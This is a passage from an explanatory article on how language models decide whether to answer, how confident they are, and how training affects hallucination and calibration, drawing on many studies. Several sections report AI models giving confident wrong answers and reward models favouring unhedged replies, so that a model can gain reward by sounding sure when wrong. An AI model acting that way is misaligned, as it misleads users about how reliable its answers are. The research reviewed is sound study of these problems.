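Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the test, so it would rank first under ordinary grading. But when it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer about two times in three rather than declining. Its score at a penalty of 3 might improve if the prompt announced the penalty, since it could then decline more often.

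Wrong guesses now also affect a general ranking. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%. Because the hallucination rate leaves right answers out of its denominator, a model's index score can fall when it answers more questions correctly. If Claude Fable 5.1 correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously left unanswered, its hallucination rate would rise from 22/32 to 22/31, or from 69% to 71%, with no new errors. With the index's weights, this would lower the score slightly more than the added accuracy would raise it, a problem the net score doesn't have.

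In 2026, Anthropic reported Claude Opus 4.6's net score with a penalty of 1. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they attach no numbers. Artificial Analysis has also applied the idea beyond short questions. Its version of a legal benchmark gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement. Accuracy remains a common headline figure for SimpleQA, although its creators did not intend the test to be used that way.

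With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a model still gains on average by giving any answer that is more likely right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues consider this penalty better than none but not suitable everywhere, since an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift.

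## Familiar names and the decision to answer

A penalty for wrong answers helps only if a model can identify which questions it is likely to get wrong. Two studies of models' internal states found a rough signal that partly identifies these questions, based on whether the name in the question is familiar.

### A signal for unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

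They then examined the model's state at the last token of each name with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a state as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Here $x$ is the state, $b$ is a constant, $d_j$ is a direction and $a_j$ is its strength, which is zero for most directions at any one token. Each direction is called a feature and often corresponds to something a person can name. Ferrando and colleagues scored each feature by the share of unknown names on which it was active minus the share of known names on which it was active. A feature active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known names would score 0.85.

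The best feature for unknown names worked for all four kinds of entity. It was active on the invented player Wilson Brown, on "Michael Joordan" and on an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". Another feature was active on LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine".

To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers added a multiple of one direction to the model's state while it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-name direction made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline almost every time. Adding the known-name direction made it decline slightly less often than usual, and it invented details about Wilson Brown, whom it had otherwise declined to discuss. The added vectors were about twice as large as the state, a drastic change. A second test is more convincing because it adds nothing to the state. The researchers altered the weights so that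 no part of the model could write in the unknown-name direction, and the model then declined far less often. Effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter version and in Llama 3.1.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, so post-training seems to have reused a distinction the model had already learned. The signal may also affect recall. Some attention heads carry facts about a name to the position where the answer begins, and they attend less to unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction made these heads attend less to known names too, so a model that wrongly treats a name as unfamiliar might lose access to a fact it has stored.

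### The default to decline in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how such features interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model with 30 million features in place of its MLP components. For a given prompt, they mapped which features raise or lower the activity of others, then tested the map by changing those features in the original model.

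One of the prompts concerns Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. The model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", much as a base model would. When a user asked which sport he plays, it responded with an apology and a statement that it could find no definite record of him.

The map shows two competing influences on that reply. The word "sport" activates features that promote the name of a sport. The conversation format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. A name also activates "unknown name" features by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" group. Nothing about Batkin suppresses either group, so the model declines. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the default, and the model answers "Basketball".

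The same mechanism can produce a confident error. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it declined. Karpathy's name had activated several of the "known answer" features, less strongly than Jordan's but enough to suppress the default. The model then gave a plausible paper from his field, deep learning.

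| Question | Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | "Known answer" features raised | Names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Jordan's sport | "Known answer" features lowered | Sometimes replies with a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | "Unknown name" features raised | Still doesn't decline |
| A paper by Batson | "Known answer" features raised | Makes up an answer |
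| A paper by Karpathy | "Known answer" features lowered substantially | Eventually declines |

The Karpathy error arises because the signal responds to his name, but answering the question requires a specific fact about him. The model may never have learned the title of any paper by Karpathy, or it may have stored one and failed to recall it, as often happened with well-known subjects in WikiProfile. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. DeepSeek-V3 could have invented birthdays for Adam Kalai for a similar reason, since he is also a published researcher, but nobody has traced that case.

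The attempt to make the model decline to answer about Jordan failed, which shows that the map of the mechanism is incomplete. The other changes also had to be very large compared with the features' normal activity, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. They also leave open whether the features reflect a deeper record of what the model knows or only a guess based on how familiar the name is. Such a guess would work for Batkin and Jordan but fail for people well known for something other than the fact in question.

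### Does confidence cause abstention?

Besides familiarity, a model might use its confidence in a particular answer to decide whether to decline. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, March 2026) tested this with 1,000 SimpleQA questions, converted to multiple choice with four options. Each model first had to choose one of the four, and the researchers recorded the probability of its choice after rescaling the logits to improve calibration. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. In the new prompt, they advised caution and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did.

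| GPT-4o | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 63.7% | 36.3% | – |
| Four options and abstention | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% |

GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted whether it would abstain in the second. It predicted this much better than the question's difficulty, its wording or topic, or how easily Wikipedia searches found relevant text. With confidence $C$ in per cent, the fitted relationship is approximately

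$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(C-77)/20}}$$

The model becomes less likely to abstain as its confidence rises, but there is no firm cut-off. It abstains about 73% of the time at 57% confidence, half the time at 77%, and about 27% of the time at 97%.

GPT-4o made poor use of its confidence when deciding whether to answer. Abstaining removed correct answers to 33.7% of the questions and wrong answers to only 22.9%, so accuracy on the questions it still answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. On a separate set of questions, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90, so it should have done far better by withholding its least confident answers.

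These results are correlations. To test for causation, Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B, whose internal states they could change. They chose 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. On 25 of them it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and on the other 25 it preferred its answer only slightly. They took the difference between the average internal states for the two groups as a direction for high confidence, then added or subtracted it while the model answered 500 other questions. They kept the change to at most about 6% of the size of the state, far less than in the Gemma 2 experiment.

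Without a push in either direction, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect on abstention to a shift in probability from abstention to the real answers.

That last figure is close to true by definition. The program always picked the most probable option, so the model abstained exactly when option 5 had the highest probability. The researchers had also built the direction from the model's preference for an answer over option 5. The experiment shows that a small change midway through the calculation can decide whether the model abstains. It is less clear whether the change affects confidence or only the tendency to choose option 5. Using a direction taken from the first round, which had no option 5, would have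 been a cleaner test.

Even if confidence does control abstention, abstaining improves accuracy only to the extent that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Gemma's confidence had an AUROC of just 0.62. Pushing the model towards low confidence cut the share of questions it answered from 93% to 33.5%, but accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 53.7% to 59.2%. The study also covers only models that abstain reasonably often and give a single-token answer without thinking. The researchers left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on just 4% of questions.

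### How instructions change the decision

In the last part of the study, the prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold. For GPT-4o, the threshold $T$ at which it abstained half the time was roughly

$$T = 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

A model that followed the instruction would have $T = C$. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o reached the halfway point at a threshold of 46%, so it was much too cautious. In the tests by Kalai and colleagues, which stated a penalty for errors, four newer models answered far too often. The same instruction had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, 13 of which made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%, and used the most effective one. How often a model abstains therefore depends partly on how the prompt is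 worded.

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, November 2026), a pilot study, found a still larger effect of wording when models answer from supplied text. Each question had three parts, and the text usually covered only one or two. For example, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score is required and whether an average of 70% is enough, but the text doesn't mention averages. In half the runs, the prompt included an extra sentence instructing the model to use only the supplied text and to say so if the text didn't cover something.

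The table gives the percentage of uncovered parts on which the model made a claim anyway, as graded by two different models.

| Model | Grader | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93 | 9 |

The drop is large under both graders, but the pilot has only 30 cases, each run five times, and one person wrote the cases and checked the grading. The rules counted true additions as unsupported, so an unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. Without the extra sentence, the models had no instruction to leave out what they knew from training.

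The result concerns text supplied in the prompt and does not directly apply to knowledge stored in a model's weights. To follow the added sentence, a model has to compare the question with the supplied text. When it answers from its weights, it has no text to check and must rely on signals like those in Gemma and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The sentence was less effective against a subtler error. If the text said that most programmes require a score of 6.5, a model might answer that the required score is 6.5. Peters and Chin-Yee found the same kind of widening in summaries of research. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the grader, 17% of the covered parts in Claude Haiku 4.5's answers still contained an added or strengthened claim.

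### What reasoning training does to abstention

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that thinking makes models worse at noticing when they should not answer, although it helps them recall stored facts. They combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with false premises or missing details. In one, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A good reply would ask for it. Many of these questions have no answer as stated, so the test mostly measures whether a model notices a fault in the question, not a gap in its own knowledge.

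To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained correctly 24% less often on average. They also did worse on mathematics problems with missing information, often making up the figures they lacked. When one of them, s1.1, had more tokens for thinking, its accuracy rose but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

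The developers of the Tülu 3 models published a version from each stage of post-training, which helps to locate the cause. Training on example replies, and then on preferences between replies, mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing context. The final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, reduced abstention. A small Llama model graded all the replies, and its grades were correct on 88% of a sample that people had checked.

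The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their thinking and then gave a definite final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues call this a fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty. That seems too strong, because a system prompt describing when to abstain improved the results for both reasoning and ordinary models. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) offers a narrower explanation, that reasoning models internally register whether a problem can be solved but fail to decline when it can't be.

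Newer work on training suggests that much of the loss of abstention comes from what developers reward. In *KARL* (2026), rewarding two small models only for right answers eliminated abstention. Earlier methods that also rewarded abstention restored it but significantly reduced accuracy. The paper's method, which adjusts the reward to what the model knows, balanced abstention and accuracy better. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" could greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. A reasoning model can abstain often, as GPT-5-mini did when it declined most SimpleQA questions in the test by Kalai and colleagues.

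But the reward may not be the only cause. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), Yin and colleagues tested models on requests for which no suitable software tool was available. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems alone made the models more likely to hallucinate a tool. A prompt that switched reasoning on, without further training, had the same effect.

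## How training a model for conversation changes its confidence

Post-training affects how strongly a model favours its answers as well as whether it answers at all. The best-known evidence is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which compares the probability the model gave an answer to a multiple-choice question with how often answers given that probability were right. The two nearly matched before reinforcement learning and matched less well afterwards.

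The plots cover one model and one kind of question, where the answer is a single letter. They use token probabilities, so they don't show how certain the model's replies sounded. They also don't show which part of post-training caused the change, or whether the model got worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Calibration varied between models as well. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 was right on 93% of the questions where it gave its answers an average probability of 96%. GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of the questions where it gave its answers a similar probability.

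### Grouping answers by meaning

Most questions aren't multiple-choice, so a model's probability for one answer is split among different wordings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore put each question to a model 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning. They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if this share matches its accuracy over many questions.

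Suppose a base model answers the question about the invented bridge at Harrow Ferry 20 times:

| Reply | Number of times |
|---|---|
| "1931" | 7 |
| "It opened in 1931" | 5 |
| "1913" | 5 |
| Three other years | 1 each |

The first two replies mean the same thing, so the largest group has 12 of the 20 answers and the confidence is 60%. Counting exact wordings would have given only 35%.

Suppose a model gives its most common answer 60% of the time on each of 50 questions, and that answer is right for 30 of them. The model is calibrated at this level because its confidence matches its accuracy. If post-training then makes it give the same answers 95% of the time, they are still right for 30 of the 50 questions, so the model is now overconfident by 35 percentage points.

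### Why predicting text produces calibration

Nobody trains a base model to make these shares match its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that the match follows from the pretraining penalty. They consider questions on which a model gives its leading answer a probability of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. If the remaining probability goes to one other answer, which is right in the other 40% of cases, the average penalty is

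$$-(0.6 \ln 0.7 + 0.4 \ln 0.3) = 0.696$$

Lowering the leading answer's probability to 60% reduces the penalty:

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4) = 0.673$$

No other probability gives a lower value. The reduction is small, but the same simple adjustment works on every question of this kind, so the model should learn it during training.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its penalty. To argue that real training reaches this point, they assume, rather than prove, that pretraining makes every improvement the model can easily learn. They then have to explain when an adjustment is easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as its eventual answer, it has to change probabilities from the first token onwards. It can do this only if its internal state already reflects how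 likely it is to answer "Paris".

This leads to two predictions about when calibration may fail. It can fail with step-by-step reasoning, because the final answer depends on work the model hasn't done yet, and with reinforcement learning, which replaces the prediction penalty with a reward. If one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has 40%, a model that gives them in those proportions is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while one that always gives the first answer is right 60% of the time. A reward for right answers therefore pushes the first answer's share towards 100%.

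### Which settings keep calibration and which break it

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 experiments with Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Style of answer | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Base | A word, phrase or sentence | Good in nearly all experiments |
| Base | Step-by-step reasoning on mathematics | Poor, with too little confidence |
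| Post-trained | A word, phrase or sentence | Often poor, usually with too much confidence |
| Post-trained | Step-by-step reasoning on mathematics | Too little confidence on school problems, too much on competition problems |

Reasoning led to too little confidence on school problems. The most common answer was almost always right, but many attempts went wrong in different ways. If 12 of 20 attempts reach the right number and the rest give various wrong answers, confidence is only 60%, even though the most common answer is almost certainly right.

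Base models with fewer than a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as much larger ones. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* had suggested that calibration may improve with scale, and other studies of multiple-choice questions found the same. The results may differ because those studies measured calibration using the probabilities of single tokens.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model to narrow down the cause of overconfidence. The base version and a version trained further on example replies were better calibrated than the third, which had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. Training on example replies uses the same penalty as pretraining, and DPO doesn't, so the result fits the theory, but it comes from only one family of models.

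Another test supports the part of the theory about reasoning. The researchers trained a small add-on for Qwen base models to predict, from the question alone, how each model's answers would be distributed. Where the add-on predicted this accurately, the model was usually well calibrated. The add-on's predictions were poor when the model reasoned step by step.

The theory covers only questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect poor calibration on questions about common misconceptions, where a base model may repeat a popular mistake in most of its answers.

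### Separating the training from the chat format

People usually use post-trained models in a chat format, which marks the user's turns and the model's. Either the training or the format could have caused the poor calibration. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested post-trained models with and without the format to separate the two effects. They used six pairs of open models and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters.

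| Version | Average accuracy | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 6.2 points |
| Post-trained, without the chat format | 71.8% | 19.3 points |
| Post-trained, with the chat format | 72.9% | 22.0 points |

Post-training therefore accounts for about 13 of the 16 points that separate the first and last rows. The effect varied widely between models. The error rose from 5.7 to 10.9 points in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and from 6.2 to 42.1 in the smallest Gemma 3 model tested. That Gemma model answered 58% of questions correctly, so its error was about the same as if it had assigned a probability of 100% to every answer it chose.

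### Whose answer is it?

The chat format had a larger effect when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models to judge an answer. They showed each model a question and a possible answer, either in the model's own turn or in the user's, and asked how confident it was that the answer was right. They did this for all four options. The table gives the average increase in confidence when the answer was in the model's turn.

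| How the model expressed its confidence | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" when asked whether the answer is right | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| A percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| A word or phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

The paper's summary gives the increase as up to 26%, which is the largest average increase in percentage points for the open models. For the larger Qwen3 model, the increase on the scale of words was 46 points.

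Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. The models were less confident in an answer when it came from the user, even though other research has found that models tend to agree with users. The researchers suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as one it would have given only if it were confident. But the experimenters supplied all four options, and only one could have been the model's first choice, so the bias comes from how the prompt presents the answer and not from the model having chosen it. The prompts also differed slightly in wording ("your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other), which may explain part of the difference.

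A possible remedy for this bias, which needs no retraining, is to present the model's answer as the user's and then ask the model how likely it is to be right. A user could try this by pasting the question and answer into a new conversation. On MMLU, presenting answers as the user's reduced the average calibration error from 29 to 19 points for the probability of "true", from 61 to 43 for percentages and from 50 to 24 for the scale of words. Answers to mathematics problems and open-ended factual questions showed the same bias.

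But three of the four options for each MMLU question were wrong, so anything that lowers confidence in every option will improve the score. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report no AUROC, and their plots show little separation between right and wrong answers. Even after the remedy, confidence in the four options added up to between 135% and 243% on average, although only one option can be right. The remedy makes a model less overconfident but may not make it much better at finding its own errors.

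### How human preferences favour assured answers

In a common form of post-training, people compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score $R$. They adjust the reward model until the scores predict people's choices:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

For example, a reply that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of comparisons between them. The developers then train the language model to write replies that score well.

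Anything that leads people to choose a reply, including its tone, can raise the reply's score. If a reward model gives an extra half point to replies without hedges, the language model can gain that half point by leaving hedges out, even when its answer is wrong. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews studies suggesting that people prefer assured replies. In these studies, raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty and less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text.

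Training probably favors a plain tone over an emphatic one. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which reward models scored plain statements above those with words such as "definitely", and gave hedged statements negative scores. "It opened in 1913" would therefore score higher than either "It definitely opened in 1913" or "It may have opened in 1913".

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favor replies that state high confidence. They made two copies of each existing reply, then added a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one and from 0 to 3 to the other. Reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy above the other. That is reasonable when the reply is good, but the models did the same with replies that the original test set had marked as the worse of two.

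The effect on the trained language models was mixed, although Leng and colleagues write that ordinary reinforcement learning worsened calibration. When Llama 3 answered without reasoning first, its calibration error fell on four of six datasets. Mistral's rose on five of six, but by less than 2 points each time. Part of the reason is that training also made answers more accurate. On one set of common-sense questions, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 72% to 76%, closing some of the gap with its stated confidence, which was already above 90%.

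Leng and colleagues also tried to correct the bias in two ways. One method retrains the reward model to give higher scores to high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. The other changes the reward so that high confidence raises the score of an above-average reply and lowers the score of a below-average one. On the same common-sense questions, Llama 3's calibration error was 17.3 points with ordinary reinforcement learning and 4.6 with the second method. But the AUROC stayed at 0.58, so the confidence scores were closer to the model's accuracy on average but no better at showing which answers were wrong.

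*One Bias After Another* (2026) later tested the bias with words instead of numbers, by adding expressions of uncertainty to right and wrong answers. An unbiased reward model should score a hedged wrong answer at least as high as the same answer without the hedge. All the reward models in the study scored the unhedged wrong answers significantly higher. The researchers reduced this bias considerably, so learning from preferences doesn't inevitably produce it.

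### Repairing calibration after training

A base model can help correct the confidence of a post-trained one. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a method that does this without using the right answers. With Google's Gemma 3 12B as the base model, the method reduced GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2 to 7.0 points. For a version of Llama 3.1 trained on examples and then with DPO, the error fell from 25.2 to 5.4 points.

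*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) compared several ways to correct the confidence of a model trained with DPO, which had a calibration error of 19.5 points. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by the same number to make the probabilities less extreme, reduced the error to 11.3 points. Further training designed to improve calibration reduced it to 2.4. When the researchers trained a model only to minimise calibration error, the error fell almost to zero, but the model's accuracy was 25%, no better than random guessing.

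### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built both aims into the reward. Like the benchmark grading described earlier, an ordinary reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one makes any guess worthwhile. It also pays the same whatever confidence the model states. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence $q$ after each answer and subtracted the Brier penalty, which is the squared gap between confidence and outcome:

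$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. The average reward then depends on the confidence that the model states:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

For the middle row, the average reward is 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. Any other stated confidence gives a lower average, so the model does best by reporting its actual chance of being right. When it does, its average reward is that chance squared. An answer with an 80% chance of being right averages 0.64, so the model also gains by finding better answers.

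Without the reward for a right answer, the model could score higher by being wrong on purpose. With the Brier penalty alone, the answer with a 60% chance of being right would score −0.24 at best, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would score zero. The logarithmic penalty used in pretraining would cause the same problem even with the reward, because the 60% answer would score 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07.

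Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which supplies several paragraphs with each question. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked information it needed. They tested the model on the same kind of question and on six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | HotpotQA AUROC | Calibration error on other datasets | AUROC on other datasets |
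|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 53 points | 0.54 | 40 points | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 37 points | 0.50 | 46 points | 0.50 |
| Reward with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 3 points | 0.69 | 21 points | 0.68 |

The Brier penalty almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. Unlike Leng and colleagues' correction, it also raised the AUROC, so the stated confidence became more useful for spotting errors. A similar experiment on mathematics problems reduced calibration error to 10 points, from 26 with ordinary reward training.

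Nakkiran and colleagues measured intrinsic confidence, whereas Damani and colleagues measured expressed confidence, so the base model's calibration error of 53 points doesn't contradict the earlier finding. A base model's answers can agree with each other about as often as they should while the percentages it states are far too high. Ordinary reward training reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA, mainly because accuracy rose by 23 points, but made calibration worse on the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed.

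Instructions alone reduced error much less than the new reward did. When the researchers told the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 to 34 points. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an error of 9 points even without that analysis. Stating a confidence after reasoning also avoids a weakness of token probabilities. A model's reasoning has usually reached an answer before the model writes its final answer, so the final answer's tokens have high probabilities even if the reasoning was shaky.

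An error of 21 points on unfamiliar datasets is still large, and the model sometimes stated high confidence in several contradictory answers. The experiments also used only one small model. The training rewarded a confidence score in a separate field, so the wording of the answer stays the same unless developers train that too.

Later work has found a limit in the training method. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model learns only from the confidence values it writes during training. If it writes 95% in every attempt at a hard question, it never receives the higher reward that 30% would have brought. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that even after training with the Brier penalty, stated confidence on programming tasks clustered at the same few values for right and wrong answers. The paper proposes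 training the confidence estimate directly instead of having the model write a number, and reports that this gave better accuracy and calibration than the methods it was compared with. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the written number but adds a second one for the model's confidence in its reasoning.

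## Asking a model how sure it is, as a percentage

Damani and colleagues had to retrain a model before its percentages became accurate. A user can still ask an ordinary chatbot for a percentage, and researchers have several other ways to get a number. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) divides the methods into explicit ones, which have the model express its certainty in its reply, and implicit ones, which estimate it from other evidence, such as token probabilities.

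| Method | What it measures | What it requires | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | How strongly the model favours the tokens of its answer | The model's probabilities | One answer's probability is split among its wordings, and becomes extreme once written reasoning has named the answer |
| Probability of "true" | How likely the model is to reply "true" when asked whether an answer is right | The model's probabilities | It rises when the answer appears in the model's own turn, and some models favour "yes" whatever the question |
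| Stated percentage | The number the model writes when asked | One reply | The numbers cluster at high, round values |
| Agreement among samples | The share of repeated answers that don't contradict the answer | Several replies | It misses any error that the model repeats |
| Semantic entropy | How widely repeated answers scatter over different meanings | Several replies and a way to compare their meanings | It misses repeated errors too, and wrong grouping distorts it |

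Semantic entropy comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). The method puts two replies in the same group if each implies the other. If $p_m$ is the share of replies with meaning $m$, the simplest version is

$$H = -\sum_m p_m \ln p_m$$

Suppose a researcher asks a model ten times who designed the lighthouse at Port Ellery, an invented town.

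| Reply | Number of times |
|---|---|
| "Ida Renn" | 3 |
| "The architect was Ida Renn" | 3 |
| "Paul Oster" | 3 |
| "Karl Imhof" | 1 |

Six of the ten replies name Ida Renn, so agreement is 60%. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.90. It would be zero if all the replies agreed and 2.30 if they named ten different people. Counting the two wordings for Ida Renn as different answers would raise the entropy to 1.31.

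If the other four replies had each named a different person, agreement would still be 60%, but the entropy would rise to 1.23. Entropy therefore also reflects whether the model has one common alternative answer or several rare ones. Both numbers are calculated from the replies alone, so neither shows whether the model named the right designer of the lighthouse.

### An early hopeful result

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues found that large models' probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. They also asked models to propose an answer and then judge whether it was true. The probability a model gave to "true" helped predict whether the answer was correct, especially when the researchers first showed the model several of its own attempts. They also trained models to predict whether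 they would know the answer to a question. These models predicted this well, but their predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

These probabilities came from the model's calculations, and chatbot users normally don't see them. Post-training can also distort them. A percentage the model writes is a different measurement, and in early chatbots it was often nearly useless.

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared models' stated confidence with their token probabilities on 2,487 questions in the style of US medical examinations. Typical stated confidence ranged from 90% for Llama 3.1 70B to 100% for GPT-3.5, and it stayed above 80% for all the models whether they were right or wrong. Token probabilities were also high, but they varied more and were significantly more likely to exceed 80% for right answers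 than for wrong ones.

A model's stated confidence can be of little help in identifying its wrong answers. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination*, GPT-4o gave a confidence score of 8 or higher to 165 of its 166 right answers and to 67 of its 71 wrong ones. Discarding the answers with lower scores would have reduced the error rate only from 30% to 29%.

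### Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, May 2026) is the broadest recent test of stated percentages. It tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated a confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time, but the gap differed greatly between sets. The table gives averages over the 11 models, calculated from the published results.

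| Question set | Task | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 91% | 96% |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 82% | 94% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school test | 84% | 59% |
| LifeEval | Predicting a person's age at death | 61% | 53% |
| HaluEval | Judging answers supplied by the researchers | 69% | 52% |

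The models were overconfident on the logic puzzles by about 25 percentage points and underconfident on the reading questions by 12. Overall overconfidence therefore depends on how many hard questions a test contains. The logic average also combines four models that solved at least 95% of the puzzles with the other seven, which solved at most 45%. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, solved 34% and stated an average confidence of 89%.

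In HaluEval, 52% of the supplied answers were true. The prompt presented each answer as the model's own, which may have raised the model's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found this effect when they moved answers between the user's turn and the model's.

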